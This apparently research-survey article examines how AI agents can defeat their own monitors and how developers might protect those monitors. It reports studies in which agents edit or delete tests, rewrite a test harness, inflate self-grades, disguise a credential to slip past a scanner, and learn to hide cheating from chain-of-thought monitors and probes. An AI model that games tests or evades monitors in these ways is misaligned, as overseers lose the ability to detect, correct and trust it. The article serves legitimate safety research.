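# Protecting an AI agent's self-monitor from the agent's own optimization

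## What a self-monitor is and how the agent around it can defeat it

An AI agent works toward a goal over many steps. It edits files, runs programs or sends messages, looks at what happened, and chooses what to do next. A person cannot check every step of a run that lasts for hours, so developers add software to do it. A self-monitor is a part of the agent, or a process attached to it, that judges the agent's actions, reasoning or internal states while the agent works. Its verdict may be a flag, a score or a written report.

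Training changes the rest of the agent so that it scores higher on its tasks, and the agent itself searches for actions that will complete the current task. A monitor that halts some of those actions can lower the score and delay the task, so both training and the agent's search can work against the monitor. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) lists an incentive to disable monitoring systems among the ways a badly specified agent can go wrong. *Defining Monitorable and Useful Goals* (Hudson, 2025) explains that almost any goal gives an agent some reason to keep the monitor from raising a flag, because a flag brings interference and the agent is more likely to reach its goal without interference.

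### A coding agent and the tests that grade it

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to fix a bug in its billing software. The company's files include tests, which are short programs that run the software on known inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. The task counts as done when every test passes. The agent can open, edit and run any file, including the tests, so it can make a failing test pass by fixing the software or by changing the test. A self-monitor flags changes to the tests and can pause the run until a person has reviewed them.

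*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) put agents in almost this position. Each agent received a problem, a solution file, a file of test cases and the script that runs them, and could edit all four. The researchers held back some test cases without telling it. On 145 problems with clear answers, OpenAI's Codex wrote expected answers straight into its solution 0.7% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Code 2.1%. Google's Gemini CLI modified the test files in 0.7% of cases and deleted them in 3.4%. On nine other problems, whose tests reject some valid answers, all three agents wrote in the expected answers far more often, 22% to 44% of the time. The agents ran on 2025 models, so these rates are a poor guide to current ones. Gemini's solutions were correct in every case where it deleted the tests, and Gabor and colleagues think it had learned in training to tidy up its own test files,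 so a monitor that flags every change to a test will raise false alarms.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a real monitor that can also pause the agent. It reviews everything a long-running model has done so far for signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. The monitor can then pause the session and alert the user, who may let the work continue if the alarm was false.

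An agent's policy is the part that chooses its actions. Leike and colleagues define a policy as a mapping from the history so far (every past action and observation) to a probability distribution over the next action. The coding agent's policy is a neural network that reads the transcript of the run and produces the next command. A reward is a number that scores what the agent did, here 1 if all the tests pass and 0 if any fails. In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts many tasks and receives a reward for each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights (its numerical parameters) to make outputs like those in the high-scoring attempts more likely.

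That procedure gives a 1 whether the agent repairs the program or edits the test. *SpecBench* (2026) measures the consequences on 30 programming tasks by comparing an agent's pass rates on visible and hidden tests. The gap between the two rates would be zero for an agent that had built what the developer asked for, and it widened as the tasks grew more complex.

An agent commits reward tampering when it influences the process that computes or supplies its reward instead of doing the intended task. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) works out formally when an agent has a reason to do this. Its definition excludes cases where the agent exploits flaws in the process but leaves the process alone. A coding agent therefore tampers if it rewrites the tests' expected answers, but only exploits the tests if it copies those answers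 into its program. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), on rewards for coding agents, counts changes to the tests, stored sample data, expected outputs and the markers that cause a test to be skipped as tampering, so the monitor in the example has to watch more than one folder.

### Three forms of self-monitor

A reasoning model writes text, called its chain of thought, before it answers or acts. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) argues that the model needs this text when a task is hard enough. Nearly all leading systems use the Transformer architecture, in which information moves from earlier layers to later ones while the model computes each piece of text. To carry a result from a late layer back to an early one, the model has to write something down.

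A chain-of-thought monitor is an automated reader of that text, typically another language model. In the billing example, it might find a plan to loosen a test several steps before the agent changes any files. Misbehaving models have written things as blunt as "Let's hack". OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reading the reasoning can be far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone. But Korbak and colleagues warn that a model may write down harmless-looking steps while the incriminating reasoning stays in its activations, the numbers the network computes internally as it runs.

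A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's activations directly. The simplest recipe, described in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), is to pick a layer, record its activation vector for each input, and fit a linear classifier that predicts some property of the input from that vector. For a passage of *n* tokens (word fragments) with activation vectors *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, the probe multiplies each vector by a learned vector *w*, averages the results, adds a constant *b*, and converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1. It flags the passage if the score exceeds a threshold τ. To build a probe for the coding agent, a developer would collect activations from runs with and without test tampering and fit *w* and *b* to tell them apart.

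Probes need little extra computation because they use activations the model has already computed. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe probes that matched or beat language-model classifiers at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Their findings informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini. Those probes look for cyberattack requests in users' prompts, which is easier than judging the agent's own conduct because the prompt is already fixed when the probe reads it. Even there, probes trained on short inputs failed on long ones until the researchers changed the design.

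The remaining form is the agent's own report on itself. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained to follow its answer with a second output, which lists the instructions it should have followed, whether it followed them, and where it was unsure. A separate reward model scores this confession only for honesty, and the score does not affect the reward for the answer. In one example, the model was asked for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. It labelled its sentences with the required counts, then admitted in the confession that it had missed them. Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke instructions and failed to admit it an average of 4.4% of the time. The experiments were small, and a confession reveals misbehaviour, such as a coding agent editing a test, only after it has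 happened.

### What the verdict is for

Operators can use a verdict to stop an action, alert a person, write a log entry or supply reward. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes a classifier that checks each tool call (each request the agent makes to other software) and aims to block those that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. A verdict used to block an action must arrive before the action happens, and every false alarm wastes time. A log entry can arrive later and doesn't stop anything, but investigators can consult it after a failure. The agent also has more to gain from defeating a monitor that can pause the run than one that only writes to a file, because the first is a bigger obstacle to finishing the repair.

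Using the verdict as reward is fundamentally different because it can reward the agent for evading the monitor. Suppose the developers of the coding agent subtract a point from every run that the monitor flags. An agent that stops touching the tests avoids the penalty, and so does an agent that touches them in a way the monitor misses. Both get the same score, and the training algorithm receives only the score. Hudson thinks a plain penalty for being caught effectively trains the model to keep the behaviour and trick the monitor.

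Developers can end up using a monitor this way without deciding to. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses a case at OpenAI in which the language models that graded some training runs could see chains of thought, and their scores fed into the reward. Korbak and colleagues point out that this can also happen more slowly, because a team that uses a monitor only to find and fix loopholes in its training tasks may still be selecting, from one training run to the next, for models whose loopholes the monitor does not find.

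### Pressure from training and pressure from planning

Training pressure is a change in the policy that comes from rewarding some outputs over others. For example, over ten thousand training runs, the coding agent may sometimes edit a test, and its chain of thought may mention some of these edits and, by chance, leave out others. If the monitor flags the runs that mention an edit, and flagged runs lose reward, then runs with unmentioned edits become more common. The agent need not plan to hide anything, or even represent that something is reading its text.

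This can happen even when the monitor is not part of the reward. Korbak and colleagues note that the same weights usually produce both the chain of thought and the final answer, so rewarding answers that look good can also change the reasoning that leads up to them. Monitoring can also suffer from *reward misspecification*, in which the reward favours something other than the intended task. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), models that had learned from such a reward exploited it at least 59% of the time on coding tasks, compared with at most 15% for control models, and monitors reading their reasoning mostly missed the exploitation. Some of the coding models' reasoning had shrunk to short, uninformative phrases.

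Planning pressure arises when the agent, searching for actions that reach its goal, finds actions that work against the monitor. Here the agent does have to represent the monitor, predict how it will react, and choose an action because of that prediction. In a clear example from OpenAI's account of its long-running model, a scanner blocked the model's attempt to use a credential, so the model disguised the credential until the scanner no longer recognised it. The model wrote, both in its reasoning and to the user, that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

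It is some comfort that the model wrote this down. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* treats models' difficulty in controlling their written reasoning as reassuring. But this limitation belongs to particular models, and Korbak and colleagues expect that later ones may learn to obfuscate their reasoning on purpose.

A remedy for one pressure can leave the other in place. Developers can remove the direct training pressure by keeping the monitor's verdict out of the reward, but an agent that finds the monitor's settings file can still plan around the monitor. Hiding the monitor from the agent makes planning harder but doesn't reduce the training pressure, which doesn't depend on what the agent knows. The two pressures can also reinforce each other, because when a plan against the monitor succeeds during training and the run earns its reward,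 training makes similar plans more likely.

### Disabling, gaming and routing around

An agent can disable its monitor by shutting it down or keeping it from starting. The agent in the billing example may be able to do this if the monitor runs on the same machine, with settings the agent can edit. The person in charge then receives no flags, which looks the same as a clean run unless somebody checks that the monitor is still running.

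When an agent games its monitor, the monitor keeps running but returns a false verdict. For example, the agent changes a test and describes the change as routine maintenance, and a language-model monitor accepts the description. A probe would be gamed if the agent's activations during tampering came to resemble those during ordinary work, so that the score stayed below τ. Training pressure can cause this without the agent planning it.

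When an agent routes around its monitor, the monitor keeps running and is still correct about what it sees. For example, the agent could leave the test files alone but change a setting elsewhere that decides which tests run, or write the expected answers into the billing software. The monitor would then correctly report that the tests are unchanged. *The Verification Horizon* treats changes to the test-running machinery as a separate risk that is hard to police because some of these changes are legitimate compatibility fixes. OpenAI's example of the disguised credential is close to gaming, because the scanner did inspect the model's action but looked for the credential only in its usual form.

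### Why a monitor inside the agent is a special case

Any overseer can be fooled, but a self-monitor is also vulnerable because it may share weights, memory, files or training with the agent it judges. With shared weights, an update that makes the agent better at passing tests also changes the network that judges it. With shared memory, the monitor reads the agent's justification for editing a test before it reads the edit. With shared files, the agent can access the monitor's code, and with shared training, one flawed reward can corrupt both. Developers accept these risks because sharing can give the monitor more information about the agent. A probe needs access to the agent's activations, and Hudson describes monitors built as a reporting head, an extra output on the same network, with all the information that the acting part uses.

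Sharing a model and a conversation with the agent can bias a monitor's verdict even when nothing has been optimized against the monitor. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested ten language models as judges of code and computer actions. Models tended to rate an action as safer or more correct when it appeared as their own earlier output than when a user presented the same action in a fresh conversation. On code patches, the chance that a working patch received a higher rating than a broken one was 0.99 in a fresh context and 0.89 when the model rated the patch in the same response that produced it. In one setting, the bias made a monitor five times as likely to approve a patch influenced by malicious instructions planted in the code. A larger reasoning budget did not consistently help.

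The bias was strongest when the model judged something it had just generated, and telling a model that it had written the code did not by itself produce the bias. Developers who test a self-monitor only on examples from other sources will therefore tend to overrate it. The coding agent's monitor could pass such a test and still approve the agent's own edits too readily.

### Six ways to protect the monitor

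One proposal is never to train on the monitor's verdict, so that no output earns reward for escaping a flag. A second allows training on the verdict under fixed conditions, such as keeping another monitor out of training to check the result. A third, structural isolation, puts the monitor where the policy cannot change it, behind separate learning signals, weights or permissions. Hudson and Everitt and colleagues instead design goals under which the agent gains nothing by interfering with the monitor. Advocates of endorsement want an agent that prefers to have a working monitor and would keep it if it could rewrite its own code. A sixth proposal is to make interference evident, using logs that reveal later changes and tripwires, which are checks that serve only to show that something has touched them.

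## The case for never training on the monitor's verdict

The simplest protection is to leave the monitor as it is and keep its flags out of the agent's reward, though developers may still act on the flags in other ways. In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gives the strictest version of this rule, which is to train on the model's final output and never on the method that produced it or on any technique for inspecting that method.

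Supporters of the rule argue that penalising an agent when its monitor flags it favours undetected violations as well as honest work. Mowshowitz cites a 2022 version of this argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, who held that training against a detector of bad thoughts favours both better thoughts and bad thoughts that are harder to detect.

### A worked example

Suppose the coding agent from the billing example breaks a rule in 10% of its runs (all numbers here are invented for illustration). In 8% of runs, the agent writes that it will loosen a test and then does so, and the monitor catches 95% of these violations. In the other 2%, the agent loosens a test while reasoning about something else, and the monitor catches only 10%. If there are no false alarms, the monitor flags 7.6% + 0.2% = 7.8% of runs, which is 78% of all violations.

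The developers now take away the reward for every flagged run. Suppose training removes all the plain violations and leaves the disguised ones alone.

| | Before training on flags | After |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a violation | 10% | 2% |
| Runs the monitor flags | 7.8% | 0.2% |
| Share of violations the monitor catches | 78% | 10% |
| Runs with a violation the monitor misses | 2.2% | 1.8% |

The agent now breaks the rule a fifth as often, and slightly fewer violations go undetected. But the developers know much less about the agent than before. If they still believe that the monitor catches 78% of violations, they will divide 0.2% by 0.78 and conclude that about 0.26% of runs contain one, when the true figure is nearly eight times that.

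The example also favours training, because it assumes that no plain violation becomes a disguised one. Suppose a run earns 1 if the tests pass without a flag and 0 otherwise, and that loosening a test always makes it pass. Plain cheating then earns 0.05 on average and disguised cheating earns 0.9. If the agent can solve a task honestly half the time, honest work earns 0.5, so training will reinforce disguised cheating once the agent has stumbled on it. If one in eighteen of the plain violations becomes disguised instead of disappearing, missed violations return to 2.2% of runs, the rate before the developers started training on the verdict. If a larger share becomes disguised, the rate ends up higher than that.

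### What happened when OpenAI put a monitor in the reward

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI measured how much a chain-of-thought monitor can catch and then trained an agent against one. They first monitored a reasoning model from the same family as o1 and o3-mini, OpenAI's most advanced at the time, while it trained on coding tasks. The model earned reward by making all of a task's tests pass. The monitor was GPT-4o, a weaker model, prompted to look for cheating.

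During training, the model discovered two tricks that worked on nearly every task. One made the program exit before all the tests had run, and the other raised an exception that caused tests to be skipped. A simple text search could find both tricks afterwards, which let the researchers count how many uses each monitor had caught. A monitor that saw only the model's actions and outputs caught 60%, and one that also read the reasoning caught 95%. The difference was larger for the early exit, at 40% against 93%. Reading the reasoning raised the rate of false alarms only slightly, with about 77% of that monitor's flags matching the text search, compared with 81% for the other. Both figures probably understate the monitors' accuracy, because the monitors were looking for any kind of cheating and the search covered only these two tricks.

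In the second experiment, Baker and colleagues trained a less advanced reasoning model on similar tasks. The model could edit the tests and the software that ran them, although it was instructed not to. A run counted as cheating if every test passed but at least one failed after the researchers undid the model's changes to the tests. Rewarded only for passing the tests, the model cheated more and more, and its chain of thought showed this openly. By halfway through training, a monitor that read only the chain of thought caught almost every case.

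The researchers then changed the reward so that a run had to pass the tests and avoid being flagged by the monitor. Early in training, the penalised agent produced more genuine solutions than the agent trained without the penalty and cheated no more often. By the end it still cheated less than the other agent, but it cheated at a significant rate and the monitor caught almost none of it. In a typical case, the agent reasoned about possible fixes and files to look at, then edited a test so that it would pass trivially.

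They also tried using the monitor to filter the finished agent's output, discarding flagged attempts and asking for new ones, up to 32 attempts per task. For roughly the first quarter of training, the penalised agent gave more genuine solutions than the filtered, unpenalised one, at the same rate of cheating. After that, cheating rose quickly in the penalised agent's accepted answers but stayed low in the filtered agent's. But midway through training, the unpenalised agent cheated so often that frequently none of its 32 attempts passed the filter.

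This closely matches the worked example, with less cheating and a monitor that had become almost useless. But the monitor in this experiment had no access to the agent's actions, and anyone who looked at the edited test would have noticed such a crude cheat. Baker and colleagues accept that complicated cheats may be much harder to carry out without written reasoning. The models are also old. So the experiment shows that ordinary training can produce hidden cheating, but not how much pressure it would take to produce it in a current model.

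### When the agent writes its own grade

The problem is starker when the verdict is the agent's own report, since the agent can write a more favourable one. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) worked out when this benefits the agent. They use "wireheading" to mean manipulating the measurement of reward instead of doing the task. The term comes from experiments in which rats compulsively stimulated the pleasure centres of their own brains.

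In their model, rewards lie between 0 and 1. One action, always available, makes the measured reward 1 whatever the state of the task. Any action that works on the task earns at most *r* on average, where *r* is less than 1. A reward one step later counts for a fraction γ of its value, a reward two steps later for γ², and so on. An agent that manipulates the measurement at every step therefore collects 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), which is the most that any agent can collect. An agent that works honestly for one step earns at most *r* now and at most γ/(1 − γ) afterwards. The difference between the two is at least

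1/(1 − γ) − [*r* + γ/(1 − γ)] = 1 − *r*.

In every state, manipulation therefore earns more reward than honest work, by at least 1 minus the best task reward. If an agent's best honest summaries earn 0.2 on average, it gives up at least 0.8 with each honest step. A more skilful agent gives up less, but it still gives up some reward unless its work is perfect.

Africa and Ting give three conditions under which manipulation wins. The agent must be able to influence the measurement that supplies its reward, it must keep that influence from one round to the next, and the manipulated reward must stay above the honest one for a sustained period. Keeping the self-report out of the reward breaks the first condition, because the grade the agent writes no longer affects its reward, even though it can still write any grade it likes.

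The lemma describes the best policy available, which a real training run may never find. The paper therefore also reports experiments on two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, trained for 500 rounds on judging the sentiment of film reviews, single-digit arithmetic and one-sentence summaries of news articles. In the Control version, the reward was an external score. In Honest, the model also graded its own answer, but the reward was still the external score. In Selfgrade, the reward was the model's own grade. Honest and Selfgrade used the same self-grading prompt, so any difference between them comes from the reward.

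When Llama graded its own summaries under Selfgrade, its reward climbed to about 0.95 while its accuracy, measured by overlap with reference summaries, stayed at about 0.05. With external grading, both were about 0.20. Mistral also inflated its grades but kept an accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic, so a model can learn to manipulate its grade and still do some of the task correctly.

Results from the Honest version suggest that the rule alone may not produce trustworthy reports. On summarization, unrewarded grades exceeded accuracy by about 0.55, compared with about 0.92 under Selfgrade, so removing the reward eliminated only about 40% of the inflation. On arithmetic and sentiment, where the right answer is clear, unrewarded grades were barely inflated. Africa and Ting also warn that a more capable model might realise that its grades affect whether people deploy it, and inflate them for that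 reason even without a reward.

### How strict the rule should be

Mowshowitz would not train on the monitor's verdict even for the early gains that OpenAI saw. He thinks an agent trained this way tends first to stop misbehaving, because that is the easier way to avoid a flag, and later to learn that fooling the monitor scores better. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, drew a narrower lesson from the same experiment, one that covers only monitors that stay fixed while the agent trains. Mowshowitz expects a monitor that changes along with the agent to fail in essentially the same way. Baker and colleagues did not test this prediction, since they trained only against a fixed monitor, and supporters of training on probes under set conditions dispute it.

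Mowshowitz thinks a monitor can also add some pressure towards obfuscation indirectly, whenever information from it affects a model, including a later one. Hardly any developer could obey a ban on such influence, because the point of monitoring is to learn something and act on it. He admits that avoiding this pressure is "really, really hard", and for indirect uses his rule is more like a limit than a ban. Each use makes the monitor somewhat less reliable, so developers should save these uses for what matters most.

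Korbak and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are more permissive. They attribute the value of chains of thought to how developers train reasoning models. The reward depends on the final answer, so training changes the reasoning only as far as that helps to produce the answer. The reasoning can therefore reveal an intention to misbehave that would lose reward if it appeared in the answer. Supervising the reasoning directly could make it stop revealing such intentions, even if the aim is only to make it shorter, tidier or less offensive. Korbak and colleagues decline to recommend that companies show chains of thought to users, because a company that does so will want the text to look safe. Baker and colleagues suggest that a separate model could write a summary for users, leaving the original chain of thought unchanged.

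But Korbak and colleagues would let a developer supervise the reasoning if that dramatically improved the model's alignment and only slightly reduced monitorability (how well a monitor can predict the agent's behaviour). They think it is plausible, "though far from clear", that some supervision of this kind would help, and they worry that an unconditional commitment to protect the chain of thought could rule it out. They ask developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and use them in decisions about training and release. For example, if monitorability fell during training, a developer could go back to an earlier version of the model.

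OpenAI's current guidance on graders, the automated systems that score training runs, is closer to the strict rule. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and set out initial guidelines for it. One guideline is that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not deployment, and OpenAI expects to revise them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) also describes tests of monitorability during training and before deployment.

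Those tests matter because companies have broken the rule by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function. The error affected three models, Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, before anyone noticed it. An earlier, smaller error had also exposed some of Opus 4.6's reasoning. OpenAI discovered its own lapse only after building a system to detect this kind of training and applying it to past training runs.

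At OpenAI, the grader that could see the reasoning scored 1.5% of the training attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of the affected models. OpenAI found that its general measure of monitorability had stayed fairly constant, and Redwood Research was mostly reassured. Redwood's reviewer still tentatively estimated a 3% chance that the models had learned to leave out concerning statements, such as mentions of power-seeking goals. If a model made such a statement in only one run in a thousand, training could remove it without changing the general measure. The training runs are also so large that a small fraction of one may involve more reinforcement learning than nearly all the published experiments on the subject. A written policy therefore offers weak protection unless software checks what the graders can read.

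### Removing misbehaviour without the verdict

The main objection to the rule is that developers who follow it can't use training to remove the misbehaviour the monitor finds. In Baker and colleagues' study, the unpenalised agent openly stated that it was cheating, and it cheated more often than the agent that had learned to hide it. A user who receives broken software needs it fixed more than they need an honest record of the cheating.

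Supporters answer that a flag is evidence of a fault in the task or the reward, which developers should fix. When the two tricks spread through OpenAI's training run, the researchers fixed the bugs that allowed them, and the rate of each trick dropped quickly. In the billing example, the developers could restore the original tests before scoring each run. An agent that edits a test would then gain nothing, whether or not it mentions the edit in its reasoning. This kind of repair removes the reward even from disguised violations that the monitor misses, which a penalty for flags cannot do.

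Developers can also penalise bad conduct without looking at the reasoning. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's guidelines recommend adjusting graders to penalise models that try to exploit their test environments. A grader without access to the reasoning will miss more, as the action-only monitor did when it missed 40% of the tricks. Training will also favour actions that get past the grader. But the developers will still have a chain-of-thought monitor they haven't trained against, which may reveal what the grader is missing.

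Repairs guided by the monitor can still select for loopholes that it misses, but Baker and colleagues call this pressure very slight and found no evidence of any effect. Work that nobody can easily check is a harder problem for the rule. A developer can repair a coding task by restoring its test file, but no equivalent repair exists when the task is to give good strategic advice. Korbak and colleagues say that supervising the reasoning might help on tasks that are hard to evaluate.

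Following the rule can also mean accepting a somewhat weaker model or paying more to run it, which Baker and colleagues call a monitorability tax. In OpenAI's example, a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one that reasons briefly. The smaller model is easier to monitor but needs more computation. Mowshowitz thinks companies should accept even a large tax out of self-interest, because an agent that nobody can trust is of little use for important work. He also expects them to accept less of it than they should, since some of the benefit of a safe model goes to everyone else.

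The rule also doesn't stop an agent from deliberately hiding its reasoning. In a comment Mowshowitz reproduces, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic agrees that developers should probably avoid optimizing against chains of thought, but warns that a sufficiently smart deceptive model could leave its deception out of them anyway. Mowshowitz advises against any long-term plan that depends on the model not realizing that someone is reading. The rule addresses training pressure on the monitor, and it does so incompletely if rewards on outputs alone can change the reasoning.

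The strongest reason to relax the rule comes from OpenAI's experiment, in which a small amount of training on the monitor's verdict produced a better agent. Baker and colleagues write that with a reliable count of cheating across all tasks, they could have stopped training before the agent began to hide its intent, and kept an agent that was more capable and just as safe. They could see when the hiding began because they had built tasks in which cheating was easy to detect by other means. They doubt that developers will have such a count as tasks grow more complicated and varied. Without one, a developer who sees the monitor's flags disappear can't tell whether the agent has stopped cheating.

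## The case for training on the verdict under fixed conditions

If a monitor used in training stops flagging cheating, the developer can check the agent with a second monitor that was not used in training. If the second monitor also flags nothing, the agent has probably stopped cheating, but if it still flags cheating, the agent has learned to evade the first monitor. Some researchers therefore prefer a looser rule that lets developers train on some monitors as long as they keep others out of training.

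Neel Nanda, who studies the internals of neural networks at Google DeepMind, argues in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026) that all training optimizes an imperfect proxy for what the developer wants. Passing tests is a proxy for working software, for example, and training on it produced the cheating described above. Nanda sees no reason in principle to accept imperfect proxies when training on behaviour but forbid them when training on internals. Whether they do more harm in one case than the other is an empirical question. He also thinks some goals may be easier to specify using internals, such as that a model should not behave well only because it knows someone is watching.

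Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts AI progress, agrees that no strong principle separates training on behaviour from training on reasoning. He accepts training on either only if developers keep at least one test, and ideally several, of what the model is really thinking, and never train on those tests or anything remotely similar. He considers the chain of thought the best candidate for such a test. On that view, developers could penalise the coding agent when a probe fires, provided they didn't train on its written reasoning and evading the probe didn't also make that reasoning less revealing.

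### How a probe's score reaches the network

Much of the case for using probes this way rests on how reinforcement learning updates a network. Let *p*(*y*) be the probability that the agent writes a response *y*, and *R*(*y*) the reward for it, which includes a penalty based on the probe's score. The agent's expected reward is the sum of *p*(*y*)*R*(*y*) over all possible responses. Write ∇ for the rate at which a quantity changes as the weights change. By the product rule,

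∇(expected reward) = Σ *R*(*y*) ∇*p*(*y*) + Σ *p*(*y*) ∇*R*(*y*).

The first sum covers changes in what the agent writes, with the reward for each response held fixed. The second covers changes in the reward for the same text. It is nonzero here because changing the weights changes the activations for that text, and the probe may score the new activations differently.

Policy-gradient methods, the standard algorithms for training language models by reinforcement learning, use only the first sum and treat the reward as a constant. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque et al., 2026) proves that no part of such an update passes through the probe.

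Suppose the coding agent makes four attempts at the billing bug, earning 1 point for passing the tests and losing 1 point if the probe flags the attempt. It repairs the bug in the first attempt and fails honestly in the second. In the third and fourth, it passes by editing a test, and the probe flags only the third. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 1, which average 0.5. A typical algorithm subtracts the average from each reward, so the update makes the repair and the unflagged edit more likely and the other two attempts less likely. The update contains no information about which activations the probe read or how to alter them.

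Developers could supply that information by adding the probe's score to the loss, the quantity that training minimises, and computing the gradient through the probe. This puts direct pressure on the activations, because each update then includes the change that lowers the score most efficiently. A penalty in the reward puts only indirect pressure on them, because the agent must first, by chance, produce a response that escapes the probe before training can reinforce it.

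Indirect pressure can still change the activations. All the agent's responses come from the same weights, so an update that makes one unflagged edit more likely also changes how the network processes other edits. If the responses that escape the probe tend to have unusual activations, reinforcing them may make such activations more common. One commenter on Nanda's post guesses that indirect pressure is worse, because it would teach the model to evade probes in general, while training with a gradient through one probe would mostly teach it to evade that probe. Nanda replies that researchers should test this.

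### Why the argument does not extend to chains of thought

Developers don't send a gradient through a chain-of-thought monitor either, but the agent that Baker and colleagues trained still learned to hide its intent. The monitor reads text, which is what a policy-gradient update changes. Not sending a gradient through the monitor therefore gives it very little protection, even though the same approach protects a probe from direct pressure.

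A developer can also recover more easily from the failure of a probe than from the failure of a monitor that reads written reasoning. If a probe stops working, the developer can fit a new one to the trained model's activations, perhaps at another layer or with different examples. But if penalties drive a plan out of the written reasoning and into the activations, even a better monitor of the text won't detect it.

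People can also read chains of thought directly, but they need a tool to interpret raw activations. Damaging the text therefore removes evidence that investigators already use. But penalties from a probe also change what the model writes, and the changed text may mislead human readers too, so the difference is smaller than it seems.

### Two ways past a probe

Taufeeque and colleagues tested probe penalties on programming tasks in which the model had to write a Python function and could see the test case used to score it. The model could either solve the problem or hard-code the expected answer. The researchers used deception probes fitted to examples from outside these tasks, and penalised responses with high probe scores.

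They distinguish two ways in which a model can keep cheating despite the penalty. With an *obfuscated policy*, the model changes what it writes, for example by surrounding the cheat with justifications, and the probe misses the cheat even when it reads the original model's activations on the same text. With *obfuscated activations*, the trained model represents the cheat in a way the probe doesn't detect. A developer can tell the two apart by running the same response through the original and the trained model and comparing the probe's scores.

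By the end of training, obfuscated policies often scored lower on the probe than honest ones. How often obfuscated policies arose depended on the size of the probe penalty and on the KL penalty, which grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of the original model. The KL penalty helps because the original model would rarely have written either the cheat or the elaborate excuses around it, so writing them increases the penalty. In all four models studied, training with both penalties high enough produced honest policies that passed all the tests as often as policies trained with no incentive to cheat.

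Activations also changed even without a probe penalty. In one experiment, the researchers trained models with no probe in the reward. A penalty on answer length meant that the best strategy was to write the expected output directly into the answer. The AUC of the general deception probes fell from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66. AUC is the chance that a random dishonest response scores higher than a random honest one, so guessing gives 0.5. Adding a probe penalty did not increase this *representation drift*.

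The models' stated opinions changed too. They called writing in the answer acceptable in 10% to 40% of their responses before training and in 45% to 65% afterwards. Perhaps they had stopped representing the cheat as dishonest, in which case a deception probe would have nothing to detect.

A fresh probe fitted to examples of this cheat still detected it with an AUC of 1.00, so the information remained in the activations. But general deception probes failed even when the researchers refitted them to the trained model. A developer has the examples needed to fit the fresh probe only after learning that the cheat exists.

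### Running the probe on a frozen copy

Developers can rule out drift in the reward by running the probe on a different network from the one they are training. In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire, an interpretability company, did this to reduce false claims by Google's open model Gemma-3-12B. They wanted a cheap substitute for a large model that checks each claim by searching the web.

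In their system, one probe finds checkable claims in the model's answer and another estimates which are false. The system then asks the model to keep, retract or correct each suspicious claim. A third and a fourth probe grade the retractions and corrections, and their grades serve as the reward. The researchers compute each grade by feeding the model's text into a frozen copy of the original model and running the grading probe on the copy's activations. Changes in the trained model's activations therefore can't affect the grade of any given text, so the second sum in the equation above is exactly zero.

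A model could still write text that fools the frozen copy. To make this harder, Prasad and colleagues used simple probes and multiplied the grade by separate scores for legibility and relevance. Using a frozen copy also limits the probe to detecting what the text reveals to the original model. The probe misses anything the trained model has learned to compute without writing down, which a developer might want it to catch.

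The complete system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Training the model to make fewer false claims in the first place accounted for only 10 of the 58 percentage points. Another 35 came from the model continuing more carefully after corrections were inserted into its answer as it wrote, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. For each correction, the system generated 32 candidates and used the grading probes to help choose one. With the same monitoring and inserted corrections, the untrained model already made roughly 31% fewer false claims. Much of the 58% reduction therefore depended on probes working alongside the model.

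The probes still worked after training. The grading probes chose equally good corrections whether they ran on the frozen copy or on the trained model, although the researchers checked this on only one training run. The detection probes, which had never supplied reward, caught 56% of the false claims in the trained model's answers, and 85% of their flags were correct. The model made about 63 checkable claims per answer both before and after training, so it hadn't simply become more cautious. Prasad and colleagues conclude that learning the task was easier than evading the probe, but they say further training might reverse this.

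### Two rounds of a coding experiment

Coding agents have a stronger incentive to cheat than a model that is correcting its facts, because cheating can earn full reward on a problem they can't solve. *Steering RL Training* (2025) reports a small experiment on Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba. The model was given programming problems, and a function called run_tests checked its answers. The model could write its own version of run_tests, which replaced the real one. It wasn't told this, but it learned to do it within about 100 training steps, and after training it cheated on 79% of problems.

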